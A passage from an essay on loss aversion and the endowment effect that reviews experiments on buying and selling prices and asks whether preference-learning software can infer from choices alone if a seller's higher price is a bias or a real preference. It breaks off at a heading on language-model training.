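Merkle also ran a validation study with other British participants, in which he asked directly about happiness as well. Both loss weights were higher, but anticipated losses still counted about twice as much as experienced ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the woman felt the loss of her mug as these participants felt their financial losses. Her lowest selling price would then be the mug's use value of $4 multiplied by the experienced loss weight.

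| Merkle's participants | Anticipated loss weight | Experienced loss weight | Lowest price for the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockbroker's clients | About 2.2 | About 1.2 | $4.80 |
| Validation study | 3.99 | 1.99 | $7.96 |

The software would accept $6 on the first estimate and refuse it on the second. It should sell if the experienced loss weight is below 1.5, but even for the stockbroker's clients, the margin of error extends past 1.5 in five of Merkle's six main analyses. His results are good evidence that investors expect losses to matter more than they later do, but his estimates of the experienced loss weight are too imprecise to settle whether the software should accept this offer.

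His survey may also not have captured how investors felt. An investor who calls a return "bad" may be describing the return rather than her mood, although in the validation study these ratings agreed fairly closely with ratings of happiness. Investors also rated past returns from memory of a whole quarter, and the cold-water experiment shows that memory can distort how an experience felt. Finally, few investors expected to lose money, and if those few were unusually averse to losses, the figure of 2.2 is too high.

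### What a rating scale can show

Suppose someone rates winning $200 as 4 on a scale of pleasure and losing $200 as −4. McGraw, Larsen and colleagues (2010) argue in *Comparing Gains and Losses* that these ratings don't show that the two feelings are equally strong. People naturally judge a loss against other losses and a gain against other gains, so the two numbers may be in different units, just as a "warm" day in January can be colder than a "cool" day in July.

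McGraw and colleagues asked people about an even chance of winning or losing $200. On a scale from bad to good, people rated losing nearly as bad as winning was good. But loss aversion appeared when people compared the two feelings directly on a common scale of intensity.

This weakens one of Kermer and colleagues' conclusions more than the other. Their claim that losing had no greater emotional impact than winning compares gains with losses, so it depends on people using the rating scale the same way for both. Their finding that losers felt better than they had predicted compares two ratings of the same loss by the same person, so it isn't affected if that person uses the scale differently for gains. Merkle's comparison is partly protected too, because he worded his questions about expected and past returns in the same way.

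Another problem is that people may not feel neutral about the reference point. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, measure a loss by how far it lowers a person's rating from its starting point. Suppose the woman rates keeping her mug at 2 on a scale from −5 to 5, losing it at −2, and getting a better mug at 4. The gain looks stronger if we compare only the ratings of 4 and −2. But the loss lowers her rating by four points and the gain raises it by only two, so by this measure she is loss averse.

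In earlier work, Mellers and colleagues (2021) asked people how they would feel about getting the exam grade they expected, a better one or a worse one, and asked similar questions about exercise goals and the price of headphones. People who felt good about what they expected reacted more strongly to a change for the worse than to a change for the better, and people who felt bad about it did the reverse. Mellers and Yin report a similar pattern in choices between a sure thing and a gamble, including one study in which 776 people considered jobs that differed in salary, commute, winter temperature and city safety.

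If the pattern holds for mugs, the woman should be loss averse about a mug she likes having and less so about one she has grown tired of. But part of the pattern may come from the rating scale. Someone who already rates her situation at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5 can go up by only one point but down by nine. The participants were also imagining their feelings, and Kermer and colleagues' results suggest that people are bad at imagining how losses feel.

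The mug is also cheap. Harinck and colleagues (2007), in *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses*, found in three experiments that small gains matter more to people than small losses, the reverse of the usual pattern. They suggest that people can easily talk themselves out of minding a small loss. McGraw and colleagues' criticism also applies to the part of this evidence in which separate groups of people rated gains and losses. Still, if the explanation is right, it would apply better to a $4 mug than to a share portfolio.

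### From money to mugs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns money and gambles, so it is of little use for judging how it feels to lose a mug that one drinks from every day. Investors' feelings about a bad quarter could be a poor guide to how people feel when they give up such a mug or sell goods they had planned to sell.

The closest evidence on how losses feel for goods people keep and goods they trade comes from Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2009), in *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion*. They measured people's physical arousal as they chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. When people thought like a trader, treating each gamble as one of many, their choices became less loss averse and their bodies reacted less to losses.

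This suggests that the trade frame changes how a loss feels as well as how people choose. If so, the woman's two prices could both be reasonable by the standard of experienced utility, because selling stock would hurt her less than selling her own mug. Encouraging her to think like a trader first might also make a sale less painful. A strict hedonist would welcome this. Others might object that the software would be weakening her attachment to the mug in order to sell it, and would want her to decide whether to think that way. The experiment is limited evidence about feelings, since arousal isn't the same as unpleasantness and the participants weren't giving up anything they used.

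A study of goods by Tong, List and colleagues found in 2016 that trading experience reduced the endowment effect by changing the response of the anterior insula, according to *Experience Buying and Selling Reduces Financially Costly Biases*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science. Researchers have also linked the insula, a part of the brain, to loss aversion over money. The finding fits the idea that practised traders find it less unpleasant to part with things, but a brain response is only indirect evidence of how a sale feels, and it can't show whether the seller misses the thing a week later.

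People's predictions about goods can also err in the opposite direction. Merkle cites George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler's finding that people who don't yet have an object underestimate how attached to it they will become. This is compatible with Kermer and colleagues' results, because a person without a mug may underestimate how reluctant she will be to sell it and then, once she owns it, overestimate how much she will miss it. Loewenstein and Adler measured that reluctance by selling prices, so their result doesn't show how people feel after a sale.

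Selling prices are an unreliable measure of how much a loss will hurt. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004) made people feel disgusted or sad about something unrelated and then asked them to price an object. Disgust lowered both owners' selling prices and choosers' prices, and it eliminated the endowment effect. Sadness lowered selling prices but raised choosers' prices above them. These passing moods probably didn't change how much people would miss the object a week later. If the woman had named her price after a sad film, the software would have recorded a lower loss weight, even though she might have missed the mug at breakfast just as much.

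None of these studies compared how people felt after giving up something they had been using with how others felt after giving up the same thing held for sale. An experimenter could do this by handing out mugs, asking some people to drink from theirs for a month and others to hold theirs for sale, and then buying back mugs from both groups at a fixed price. She would have to choose the sellers at random from people who had agreed to this beforehand, because if she bought only from those willing to sell, she would miss the people who minded most. Over the following weeks, she could prompt the sellers by phone at odd moments to report how they felt, and ask the same of people who had kept their mugs and people who had never had one. To apply the results to the $6 offer, she would also need to estimate how much money would make up for any difference in feeling, perhaps by giving some participants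 small unexpected sums and seeing how much their ratings rose.

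## What causes the gap, and which causes would make it a mistake

Whether the woman's $8 price is a mistake depends partly on why she asks for it. The example has so far assumed that she gives the loss of her kitchen mug double weight. But she could also ask for $8 because $6 looks like a bad deal, because she misread the question, or because she has no strong reason to do anything. Software that treats these cases alike will sometimes correct a price that reflects what she wants, or preserve one that came from a misunderstanding.

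### Expecting to keep the mug

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the woman asks $8 because she expected to keep drinking from the mug. If that is right, people should be more willing to give up things they already half expect to lose.

Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster tested this in 2011 by giving people an object and varying the chance that they could exchange it. People with a lower chance were more likely to want to keep the object, as the model predicts. Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, tried to separate the effect of expectations from the effect of being assigned a good. They found that assignment could affect choices but expectations didn't play a large part.

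Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014), in *Randomizing Endowments*, point out a weakness in experiments of this kind. Someone who plans to keep her mug expects to end up with it whether or not she is allowed to exchange it, so changing whether she is allowed to doesn't change her expectations. They therefore gave people either a university mug or 10 Swiss francs and asked for their selling or buying prices, but announced a chance that the exchange would be forced regardless of the prices named.

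The woman's numbers show what the model predicts here. Suppose there is a chance *p* that she must hand over her mug for *x* dollars, and she plans to keep it otherwise. She now expects the mug with probability 1 − *p* and the money with probability *p*. With the earlier values (4 for the mug's use, 1 for η and 3 for λ), her utility is 4 + *p*(4 − 3*x*) if she ends up with the mug and *x* + (1 − *p*)(*x* − 12) if she ends up with the money. The two are equal when

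*x* = (8 − 4*p*) / (1 + *p*),

which is her lowest selling price. For a buyer who plans to keep his money, the calculation is the same with *p* and 1 − *p* swapped.

| Chance of a forced exchange | Predicted selling price | Predicted buying price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| 25 percent | $5.60 | $2.86 |
| 50 percent | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 75 percent | $2.86 | $5.60 |

The buyer starts at $2 because in this model an unplanned purchase costs him money he expected to keep. At 50 percent, the owner and buyer have the same expectations, so the gap should vanish, and above 50 percent it should reverse.

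Neither happened. In a series of experiments with 930 people, sellers' prices exceeded buyers' prices at every probability, even 99 percent. To make people think about the forced exchange, Goette and colleagues then explained it before showing them the mug. Buyers' prices now moved about half as far as predicted, but sellers still didn't adjust theirs.

Goette and colleagues suggest that people fail to foresee how their feelings of gain and loss will change when their expectations change. That would be a mistake even by Bernheim's narrow definition, but it wouldn't show that $8 is wrong for an unexpected offer. The mistake would matter if buyers wrote to the woman about her kitchen mugs every week and she still priced each sale as if it would surprise her.

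The newest test is more favourable to the model. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, argue that earlier experimenters were wrong to assume everyone is loss averse. In theory, a chance of forced exchange makes loss-averse people more willing to swap and "gain-seeking" people, who weight gains more than losses, less willing. Averaging across both groups can therefore hide the effect.

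Researchers ran an exchange experiment with 1,024 people at the University of Bonn. Each person received one of two objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and said which they liked and wanted more. The researchers estimated loss aversion from how strongly people favoured the object they had received. They then gave each person one of two new objects and offered a real exchange for the other. In some sessions, the exchange had a 50 percent chance of being forced.

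When nobody was forced, 38 percent chose to swap, well short of half. The chance of a forced exchange left this share about the same on average, but its effect varied with λ. According to the fitted line, someone with a λ of 2.5 became about 21 percentage points more likely to swap, while someone with a λ of 1 became about 12 points less likely. The model predicts no change at a λ of 1, but the fitted line shows no change at about 1.5. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations matter but that other causes, such as attention or attachment to the status quo, probably also play a role.

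This is good evidence that expectations influence some people's reluctance to trade, but weak evidence that they explain all of it. The software has some reason to respect the woman's $8 price when an offer surprises her, but it can't assume that her price will fall to $4 just because it warned her last week.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues also classed 24 percent of their participants as gain-seeking, which complicates the case for correcting loss weights. By Ericson and Fuster's formula, an owner with a λ of 0.5 would sell a $4 mug for $3. To be consistent, a designer who sets everyone's loss weight to 1 would have to stop that sale too, but few of the arguments for correction were written with gain-seeking people in mind.

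Nor should the software estimate a person's loss weight from her gambles and apply it to goods she owns, such as mugs. In a companion experiment on paid work, Campos-Mercade and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between loss aversion in lottery choices and loss aversion in decisions about how much to work. Some earlier studies found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between caution about small gambles and reluctance to trade goods. But *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) found no such relationship in about 2,800 trading decisions by members of a representative panel of German households.

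In that study, interviewers gave each household either a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, both worth about €5, and offered to swap it at the end of the interview. Only 32 percent swapped. Half the households had known from the start that they could swap, but knowing this made no difference. Fehr and Kübler suggest that people may come to expect to keep a thing almost as soon as they receive it. This can reconcile the theory with the result, but expectations that form so fast are hard to tell apart from ownership.

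### Fear of a bad deal

People also turn down offers that fall short of what a thing normally costs. Weaver and Frederick, in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, think this accounts for much of the gap. In their model, a person has a value *v* for using a good and a reference price *r*, usually the market price. An owner asks for more than *v* when *r* is higher, and a buyer offers less than *v* when *r* is lower, because trading at *v* would feel like a bad deal. Most people value a randomly chosen mug at less than the shop charges, so the distortion normally affects sellers.

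Weaver and Frederick tested this with boxes of candy. They truthfully told some of their 125 participants that a local cinema sold the candy for $4.00, and others that a Target store sold it for $1.49.

| Price mentioned | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 |
| $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 |

With the lower price in mind, sellers asked for much less, and the remaining gap wasn't statistically significant. The cinema may have made people think of eating the candy during a film, so Weaver and Frederick repeated the experiment with mechanical pencils and changed only the price sticker. With a $2.29 sticker, sellers wanted $1.51 and buyers offered 68 cents. With a 79-cent sticker, sellers wanted 82 cents and buyers offered 92 cents.

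A third experiment used a lottery ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $2.50. Some people read that the ticket would probably be worth nothing, some that such tickets win 83 cents on average, and some that they could win as much as $2.50. The gap almost disappeared among people told the average, but in the other two groups sellers asked nearly twice what buyers offered. Ordinary loss aversion doesn't explain why an unattractive description would widen the gap. Weaver and Frederick's model explains it by proposing that a low reference price makes buyers afraid of overpaying.

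Owning an item might make sellers think that such items sell for more. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, tested this with a university water bottle that cost £6.99 in the campus bookshop. The median seller wanted £4.00 and the median buyer offered £1.00, yet the two groups gave similar estimates of what water bottles cost. In a further experiment, people judged how good the bottle was compared with others. Sellers asked for about what they thought a bottle of that quality should cost, and buyers offered much less. Achtypi and colleagues also collected 13 earlier studies in which both sides had seen the market price, and in all of them selling prices tended to be closer to it than buying prices were.

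If the woman asks $8 because mugs like hers cost $8, her price reflects what shops charge rather than what the mug is worth to her. A learner that recorded $8 as the mug's worth to her would be the one making the mistake. She should still hold out for $8 if another buyer is likely to pay it, but if $6 is the best offer she will ever get, holding out costs her $2.

She may hate to feel underpaid, and that feeling is as much hers as any other. But the feeling is about the terms of the sale, not the mug, and it might go away if the software told her that nobody was paying more.

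Fear of a bad deal explains the laboratory results better than it explains her behavior. She happily sells the mugs on her stall for $5, though they have the same shop price as the one in her kitchen, and she ought to fear a bad deal at least as much when she is at work. This fear also doesn't easily explain the results of plain swaps. The German households could swap a €5 towel for a €5 notebook, so neither choice was a good or bad deal, but most of them still kept what they had.

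### Misunderstood questions

An owner asked for the least she would accept may answer as if she were opening a negotiation. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that misconceptions like this, not loss aversion, produce the gap. When they trained people in the rules that turn a stated price into a trade, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared. In 2007 they made similar changes to experiments in which people swap one object for another, and the reluctance to swap disappeared as well.

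If they are right, the software should discard an $8 price that it got by asking and ask again more carefully, because the extra $4 reflects neither a preference to respect nor a bias to subtract.

But the gap has persisted in several experiments designed to remove misunderstandings. Fehr and Kübler followed the procedures that Plott and Zeiler recommend and still found that two thirds of households kept their item. In one version of their experiment, Goette and colleagues set the price by a random draw so that nobody could hope to influence it, and sellers' prices were still higher. Misunderstanding probably inflates some laboratory prices but explains only part of the gap.

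It matters how the software learned the woman's price. If she typed "$8" into a form, or wrote it to a buyer who might haggle, the figure could be a bargaining position. If she has turned down firm offers of $5, $6 and $7, she only had to say yes or no, so there was little to misunderstand.

### Inertia and vague values

Perhaps the woman keeps her mug because she has no motive to sell it. In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) starts from the principle that people leave things as they are unless they have a motive to change them. They have one when they expect to be better off, but not when they expect to be equally well off.

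Gal thinks preferences are vague. A person may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to about $7. If she trades only when she sees a clear benefit, she won't pay more than about $3 for the mug or sell it for less than about $7. Losses need not count for more than gains to produce this gap. If her preferences were exact, the gap would be tiny, because an extra penny would break any tie.

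Gal asked 110 students to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and could swap it, with insignificant effort, for one from the other city. More than 85 percent kept their coin. Loss aversion can't easily explain this, since someone who swaps a quarter for a quarter loses nothing.

Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, isn't convinced by the coin exchange, because it was hypothetical and even a trivial swap takes some effort. He finds a 2018 experiment by Gal and Derek Rucker more convincing. People received either a pen or a chocolate bar, and when the researchers offered an exchange, they tended to keep what they had. But when people had to choose between keeping their item and swapping it, about the same proportion ended up with the pen whichever item they had started with. Collins notes that a defender of loss aversion can reply that the new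 question changed people's reference point, but he dislikes such replies because one can invent them for almost any result.

Some evidence suggests that vague values aren't enough to explain the gap. In 1994, Richard Dubourg, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people for price ranges instead of single prices. Each buying range ran from the most a person would definitely pay to the least they would definitely not pay, and people gave the corresponding limits for selling. If vague values caused the gap, the buying and selling ranges should have overlapped, but the entire buying range tended to lie well below the selling range. Gal answers that being unsure of one's price isn't the same as having no clear preference between two things.

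An experiment with lottery tickets is harder for him to explain. *Trade-upgrade framing effects* (Sun and Mellers, 2016) describes how Bar-Hillel and Neter offered people an expensive truffle if they would exchange their ticket for one with another number. The truffle gave them a motive to act, and the tickets were equally likely to win, yet 59 percent refused. In a later study, everyone agreed to exchange a ticket for one of a different colour with the same number. The people who refused seem to have been avoiding something specific, perhaps the thought of giving away the winning ticket.

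Inertia fits the woman's two prices quite well. In the kitchen, the mug stays where it is unless she acts. At the stall, she has already decided to sell and needs a reason not to. If this is the cause, her refusal of $6 is weak evidence that she wants the mug more than the money, and it isn't evidence that she wants the money more. The software can remove the effort by selling the mug for her, but that doesn't create a preference. It would learn more by asking her to pick the mug or the $6, with neither as the default.

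### The order of her thoughts

Owners and buyers may also think of different things first. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007 that people value an object by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the answers to early questions make it harder to recall answers to later ones. An owner first thinks of reasons to keep the mug, so fewer ideas come to mind when she gets to what she could do with the money. Someone choosing between a mug and cash thinks about the cash first.

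Johnson and colleagues found that the considerations people listed differed in this way and predicted their prices. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the endowment effect went away. They also produced a similar gap among people who owned nothing.

Of all the explanations, this one most clearly identifies a fault in the woman's thinking that she would probably recognise herself. The uses of $6 didn't occur to her, so she never judged them unimportant. Infante and colleagues ask what principle of reasoning an owner violates when she asks for more, and here one could answer that she left out considerations she herself thinks relevant.

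But $4 isn't necessarily right. If she had thought of the money first, she might have forgotten how much she likes the mug, and then the lower price would have the same fault. The remedy is to have her consider both the mug and the money before she answers, and to accept whatever price she gives.

### The name of the exchange

Renaming an exchange can change how much people offer for it, which should not happen if losses matter because of what people actually give up. Sun and Mellers asked 232 people to imagine that they had a three-month gym membership and could get a six-month one by working at the gym. Some read that they could "trade" their old membership card for the new one, and others that they could "upgrade" it. On average, people offered 23.2 hours of work for the trade and 30.1 hours for the upgrade.

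People in the trade group also reported a stronger feeling of loss. Sun and Mellers concluded that the word "trade" makes people see a loss, while "upgrade" makes them see the cost of an improvement. The ratings are suggestive, but people gave them only after naming their hours, so they may partly reflect those answers.

A second study, with 340 people, changed the feeling of loss directly. Half the participants read the original wording and again offered more hours for an upgrade (30.4) than for a trade (20.6). The others read that they would have to "give up" leisure time. They offered 15.9 hours for the upgrade and 18.6 for the trade, which was not a significant difference.

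The choices were hypothetical, and participants were offering hours of work rather than a favourite possession. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that whether people see something as a loss can depend on a word. If the woman refuses to "sell" her mug for $6 but would gladly "cash it in" for the same amount, preference learners should not respect the difference between her answers.

It is less obvious which answer to keep. The lowest offers came from people who had just read that the work would reduce their leisure time, which was true in every version, so they may have understood the exchange best. A designer therefore can't safely assume that the upgrade wording shows what people want once the word "trade" no longer puts them off. Drawing attention to a loss can make people exaggerate it or notice something they had overlooked, and the hours alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

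### Several causes at once

These causes can act together. The woman might have counted on keeping her mug, seen similar ones for $8, and thought of tomorrow's coffee before the money. The software would then have to respect part of her price and discard the rest.

Suppose that, of the extra $4, the shop price accounts for $1.50, the order of her thoughts for $1, and her wish not to lose a mug she was counting on for the remaining $1.50. If only the last part deserves respect, the mug is worth $5.50 to her and the software should sell it for $6. If that part were $2.50, the mug would be worth $6.50 and the software should refuse. The software should refuse $6 only if the causes that deserve respect account for more than $2 of the extra $4.

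The experiments suggest that the gap in real prices doesn't split into a separate share for each cause. A lower price sticker, better training, an active choice and a different order of questions each removed most or all of the gap in at least one experiment. If every cause contributed a separate share, no single change could have done that. Some of these experiments were probably too small to detect any remaining gap. Sellers of the cheaper candy still asked 38 cents more than buyers offered, or about a third more.

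The causes may also work through one another. A high price sticker could be one more reason to keep the candy, and having to choose actively could bring the alternative to mind sooner. If so, there is no fact about how many of the woman's dollars come from each cause. The software could only try to determine what price she would set if she faced a plain choice, with no shop price in view and the reasons on both sides in front of her.

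Taken one at a time, the causes would call for different treatment:

| Cause | What the $8 price then means | Correct, respect or discard |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to keep the mug | A surprise sale would be a loss to her | Respect it for surprise offers, but not for sales she has planned |
| She misjudges how a sale will feel | A wrong forecast | Correct it |
| Fear of a bad deal | Roughly what she thinks such mugs cost | Discard it as a measure of the mug's value, and wait only if a better offer is likely |
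| Misunderstood question | A bargaining position or a misreading | Discard it and ask again |
| Inertia and vague values | The top of a range in which she has no clear preference | Discard it as an exact value, and treat $6 as undecided |
| Order of thoughts | Reasons to keep the mug came to mind first | Discard it and ask again once she has considered both sides |
| Wording | The name of the exchange made it look like a loss | Discard any difference due to the name alone |

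## Whether choices can show a learner which view is correct

If the software had a complete record of what the woman would do at every price, both in the kitchen and at the stall, it could predict all her choices. It still couldn't determine from that record whether it should accept $6 for the kitchen mug.

### Two models of the same seller

Researchers who infer what people want from what they do often describe a person in two parts. The *reward function* gives the value of each outcome to her. The *planner* turns those values into choices, and includes any faults in her reasoning. We can describe the woman in at least two ways:

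- **Model A:** A mug is worth $4 to her. Her planner is faulty, because it doubles the value of anything she sees as a loss.
- **Model B:** A mug is worth $4 to her, and giving up a mug she uses costs her another $4. Her planner is sound and picks whatever has the higher value.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price in the kitchen | 2 × 4 = $8 | 4 + 4 = $8 |
| Lowest price at the stall | $4 | $4 |
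| Effect on her of selling the kitchen mug for $6 | 6 − 4 = $2 better off | 6 − 4 − 4 = $2 worse off |

Because both models predict the same choice at every price, more data of the same kind doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, a learner that has seen her choices should set the odds between the models at

P(A | choices) / P(B | choices) = [P(choices | A) / P(choices | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first ratio on the right is always 1, so the learner ends with the odds it started with, however many choices it sees. Random mistakes don't help either. Suppose she sometimes picks the wrong option, more often when the options seem close. At a price of *p* dollars in the kitchen, selling seems to her better than keeping by *p* − 8 under both models, so they predict the same mistakes.

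The software could learn a little more from other goods. If she also uses a teapot worth $10 to her, Model A predicts that she will ask $20 for it and Model B predicts $14. But if she asks $20, a defender of Model B can say that giving up a thing she uses brings an extra loss equal to the value of its use. The software would have learned how the extra amount grows with a good's value, but not whether it belongs to her reward function or to her planner.

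### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The woman's record is therefore compatible with her valuing a mug at $4, valuing it at $400, or hating mugs.

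The obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and once we have a program that does that, a few more lines are enough for an absurd explanation:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces the behaviour.
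- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and her planner picks what she wants most.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks what she wants least.

In any reasonable programming language, these are close to the shortest explanations possible. Reversing both halves of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. In the reversed version, she wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer because they have to include a lot of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

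The result assumes that the learner already knows how the person would act in every situation and how her actions affect the world, so it is a strong argument against waiting for more data. But it also assumes that the learner knows nothing about how people plan, and we do know something. Ordinary knowledge of people rules out absurd explanations, such as that the woman hates mugs, but it leaves both Model A and Model B. Each describes a recognisable person, and neither is clearly simpler, since one adds a rule to the planner and the other adds a term to the reward function.

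Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as reasoning well, which it can't get from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The shared assumptions are less useful for loss aversion, because careful people disagree about whether it is a bias.

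We might also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have guessed from his manner that he holds the better hand. The call is the same either way, but we could tell the two apart if we could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Similarly, we could try to find out whether the woman ever thought about the uses of $6. But even if we could observe the processes in her head, we would still have to work out what they represent.

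### Why assuming rationality isn't enough

Economists reached a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) suppose that a person always picks what is best for her, but that her happiness with an outcome can depend on what else she could have chosen. Their most extreme example is someone who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. She would be less happy eating cake when she could have chosen death, and least happy choosing death when she could have had cake. Given the choice, she always picks cake. If we ask her whether she wants the option of cake, she says yes, because refusing it would amount to choosing death.

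We know from common sense that nobody is like this, but we can't learn it from choices alone. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that even if we saw what a person chooses in every situation, including when she chooses which options to have, her choices would be consistent with any one of those situations being the best for her. This is because each choice compares only the options available at the time, and doesn't show how she would feel if she had different ones.

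As in Bernheim's example of the shared prize, the woman's refusals therefore don't show that she would be worse off if the software sold the mug without asking her. Even proof that her planner is sound wouldn't quite establish Model B's advice, because we would also have to assume that the loss is equally bad for her whoever makes the sale.

Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful about detecting mistakes when we can make a modest assumption about what someone wants. Suppose a woman who has just seen a coin land heads three times is offered two bets on the next toss:

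| Bet | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | $85 | $120 |
| Rejected | $120 | $90 |

If she likes money equally well whichever way the coin lands, she must think that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that, after another three heads, she chooses four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If we know that she expects tails, we can infer that she prefers four oranges to five apples, even though she seems to want less fruit.

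This works because we can compare her belief about the coin with how coins behave. If the woman with the mug asked $8 because she wrongly believed that no shop sold mugs like hers, the software could correct her price in the same way. But the doubling in Model A isn't a belief about the world, so there is no fact to check it against. Kőszegi and Rabin make a related point about framing. If a new description of a decision changes what someone chooses, it may have corrected a mistake or changed what she wants. Similarly, the woman may be willing to sell at the stall because working there removes an error, or because it removes a loss she would really have felt.

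### How reward-learning methods deal with biases

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (August 2026), compares it with a method economists developed independently for the same purpose. Both methods usually assume that people maximise expected reward, apart from variation that looks random to an observer, and with both, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Assuming that people maximise reward can still work well enough in practice. The survey describes a model that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But route choice does not raise the dispute that loss aversion does, because few people would argue over whether a taste for scenic roads is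 a planning error.

Researchers have tried to relax the assumption for about a decade. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote particular biases into the planner by hand, including hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to rewards available almost immediately. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. In a related example, someone chooses donuts twice and the café once. A learner that allows only for random mistakes infers that she prefers donuts, but their learner gave a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café.

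That seems a reasonable reading of her behaviour, and people whom Evans and colleagues showed Alice's route also favoured temptation as the explanation. But the researchers had decided before seeing any data that the pull of a nearby donut belongs in the planner, not the reward function. A designer who writes a loss weight into the planner has likewise adopted Model A before the software learns anything about the woman.

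Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either she plans nearly optimally or the learner already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated people moving around a grid, whose biases included short-sightedness and overconfidence but not loss aversion. When the learner knew the rewards in some tasks, it earned 89.5 percent of the possible reward on average in the others, compared with 79.7 percent if it assumed random mistakes and 67 percent if it assumed perfect planning. However, the neural network used to learn the biases planned imprecisely. For simulated people with no bias, an exact planner earned 98.1 percent and the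 learned one only 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

For the mug, which model the learner inferred would depend on the designers' assumptions. If they specify that mugs at the stall are worth $4 to the woman, the learner infers from her sales there that she plans soundly. It then applies the same planner to the kitchen and infers that selling the mug she uses would cost her $8, as in Model B. If they instead specify that some of the mugs in her kitchen are worth $4 to her and that losing them costs her nothing more, it learns a planner that doubles losses, as in Model A. Assuming that she plans nearly optimally also favours Model B, because that model's planner makes no errors.

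Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases to test how much it matters whether a learner has the right planner. A learner that treated a bias as random error could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour. With the right planner, though, a learner could often infer more about a biased person's goals than about a rational person's. For example, a far-sighted driver may merge in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, while a short-sighted one swerves out to overtake only if she does. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed random error.

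In Chan and colleagues' randomly generated test environments, loss aversion was the only bias that never made behaviour more informative. Their way of simulating it also reproduces the problem with the mug. They changed how strongly the simulated person reacts to rewards, which they note is equivalent to planning soundly for a different reward function. They could call her behaviour irrational only because they had chosen her true rewards. They used simulated people partly because researchers have no independent access to what real people want.

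An easier approach is to estimate how erratic someone's choices are without identifying her biases. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that this improved inference even when people's errors were systematic, and that it is safer to underestimate a person's rationality than to overestimate it. This would sensibly make the software less confident about what the mug is worth, but it wouldn't favour either model.

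*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a more encouraging result about yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. Under certain conditions, a learner can recover exactly how a person trades off one kind of mistake against another, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. But the method treats that trade-off as the person's preference. If the woman risked her mug in such decisions and her loss weight affected the trade-off, the learner would count the loss weight as part of her preference.

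The newest work, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. It models someone who is still finding out, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the only assumption is that her average regret shrinks towards zero, a preference learner can identify her best option but can't reliably recover how much she values the others. It can recover those values too if her estimates of the rewards converge on the true ones and she chooses better options more often.

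Suppose the woman's kitchen price fell from $8 to $4 over several years of trading. This method would treat the later price as closer to the truth, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that experience brings people's choices closer to what they want. As with List's traders, though, experience may have changed what she wanted. If her price stayed at $8, the method would give no reason to correct it.

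### Loss aversion in language-model training

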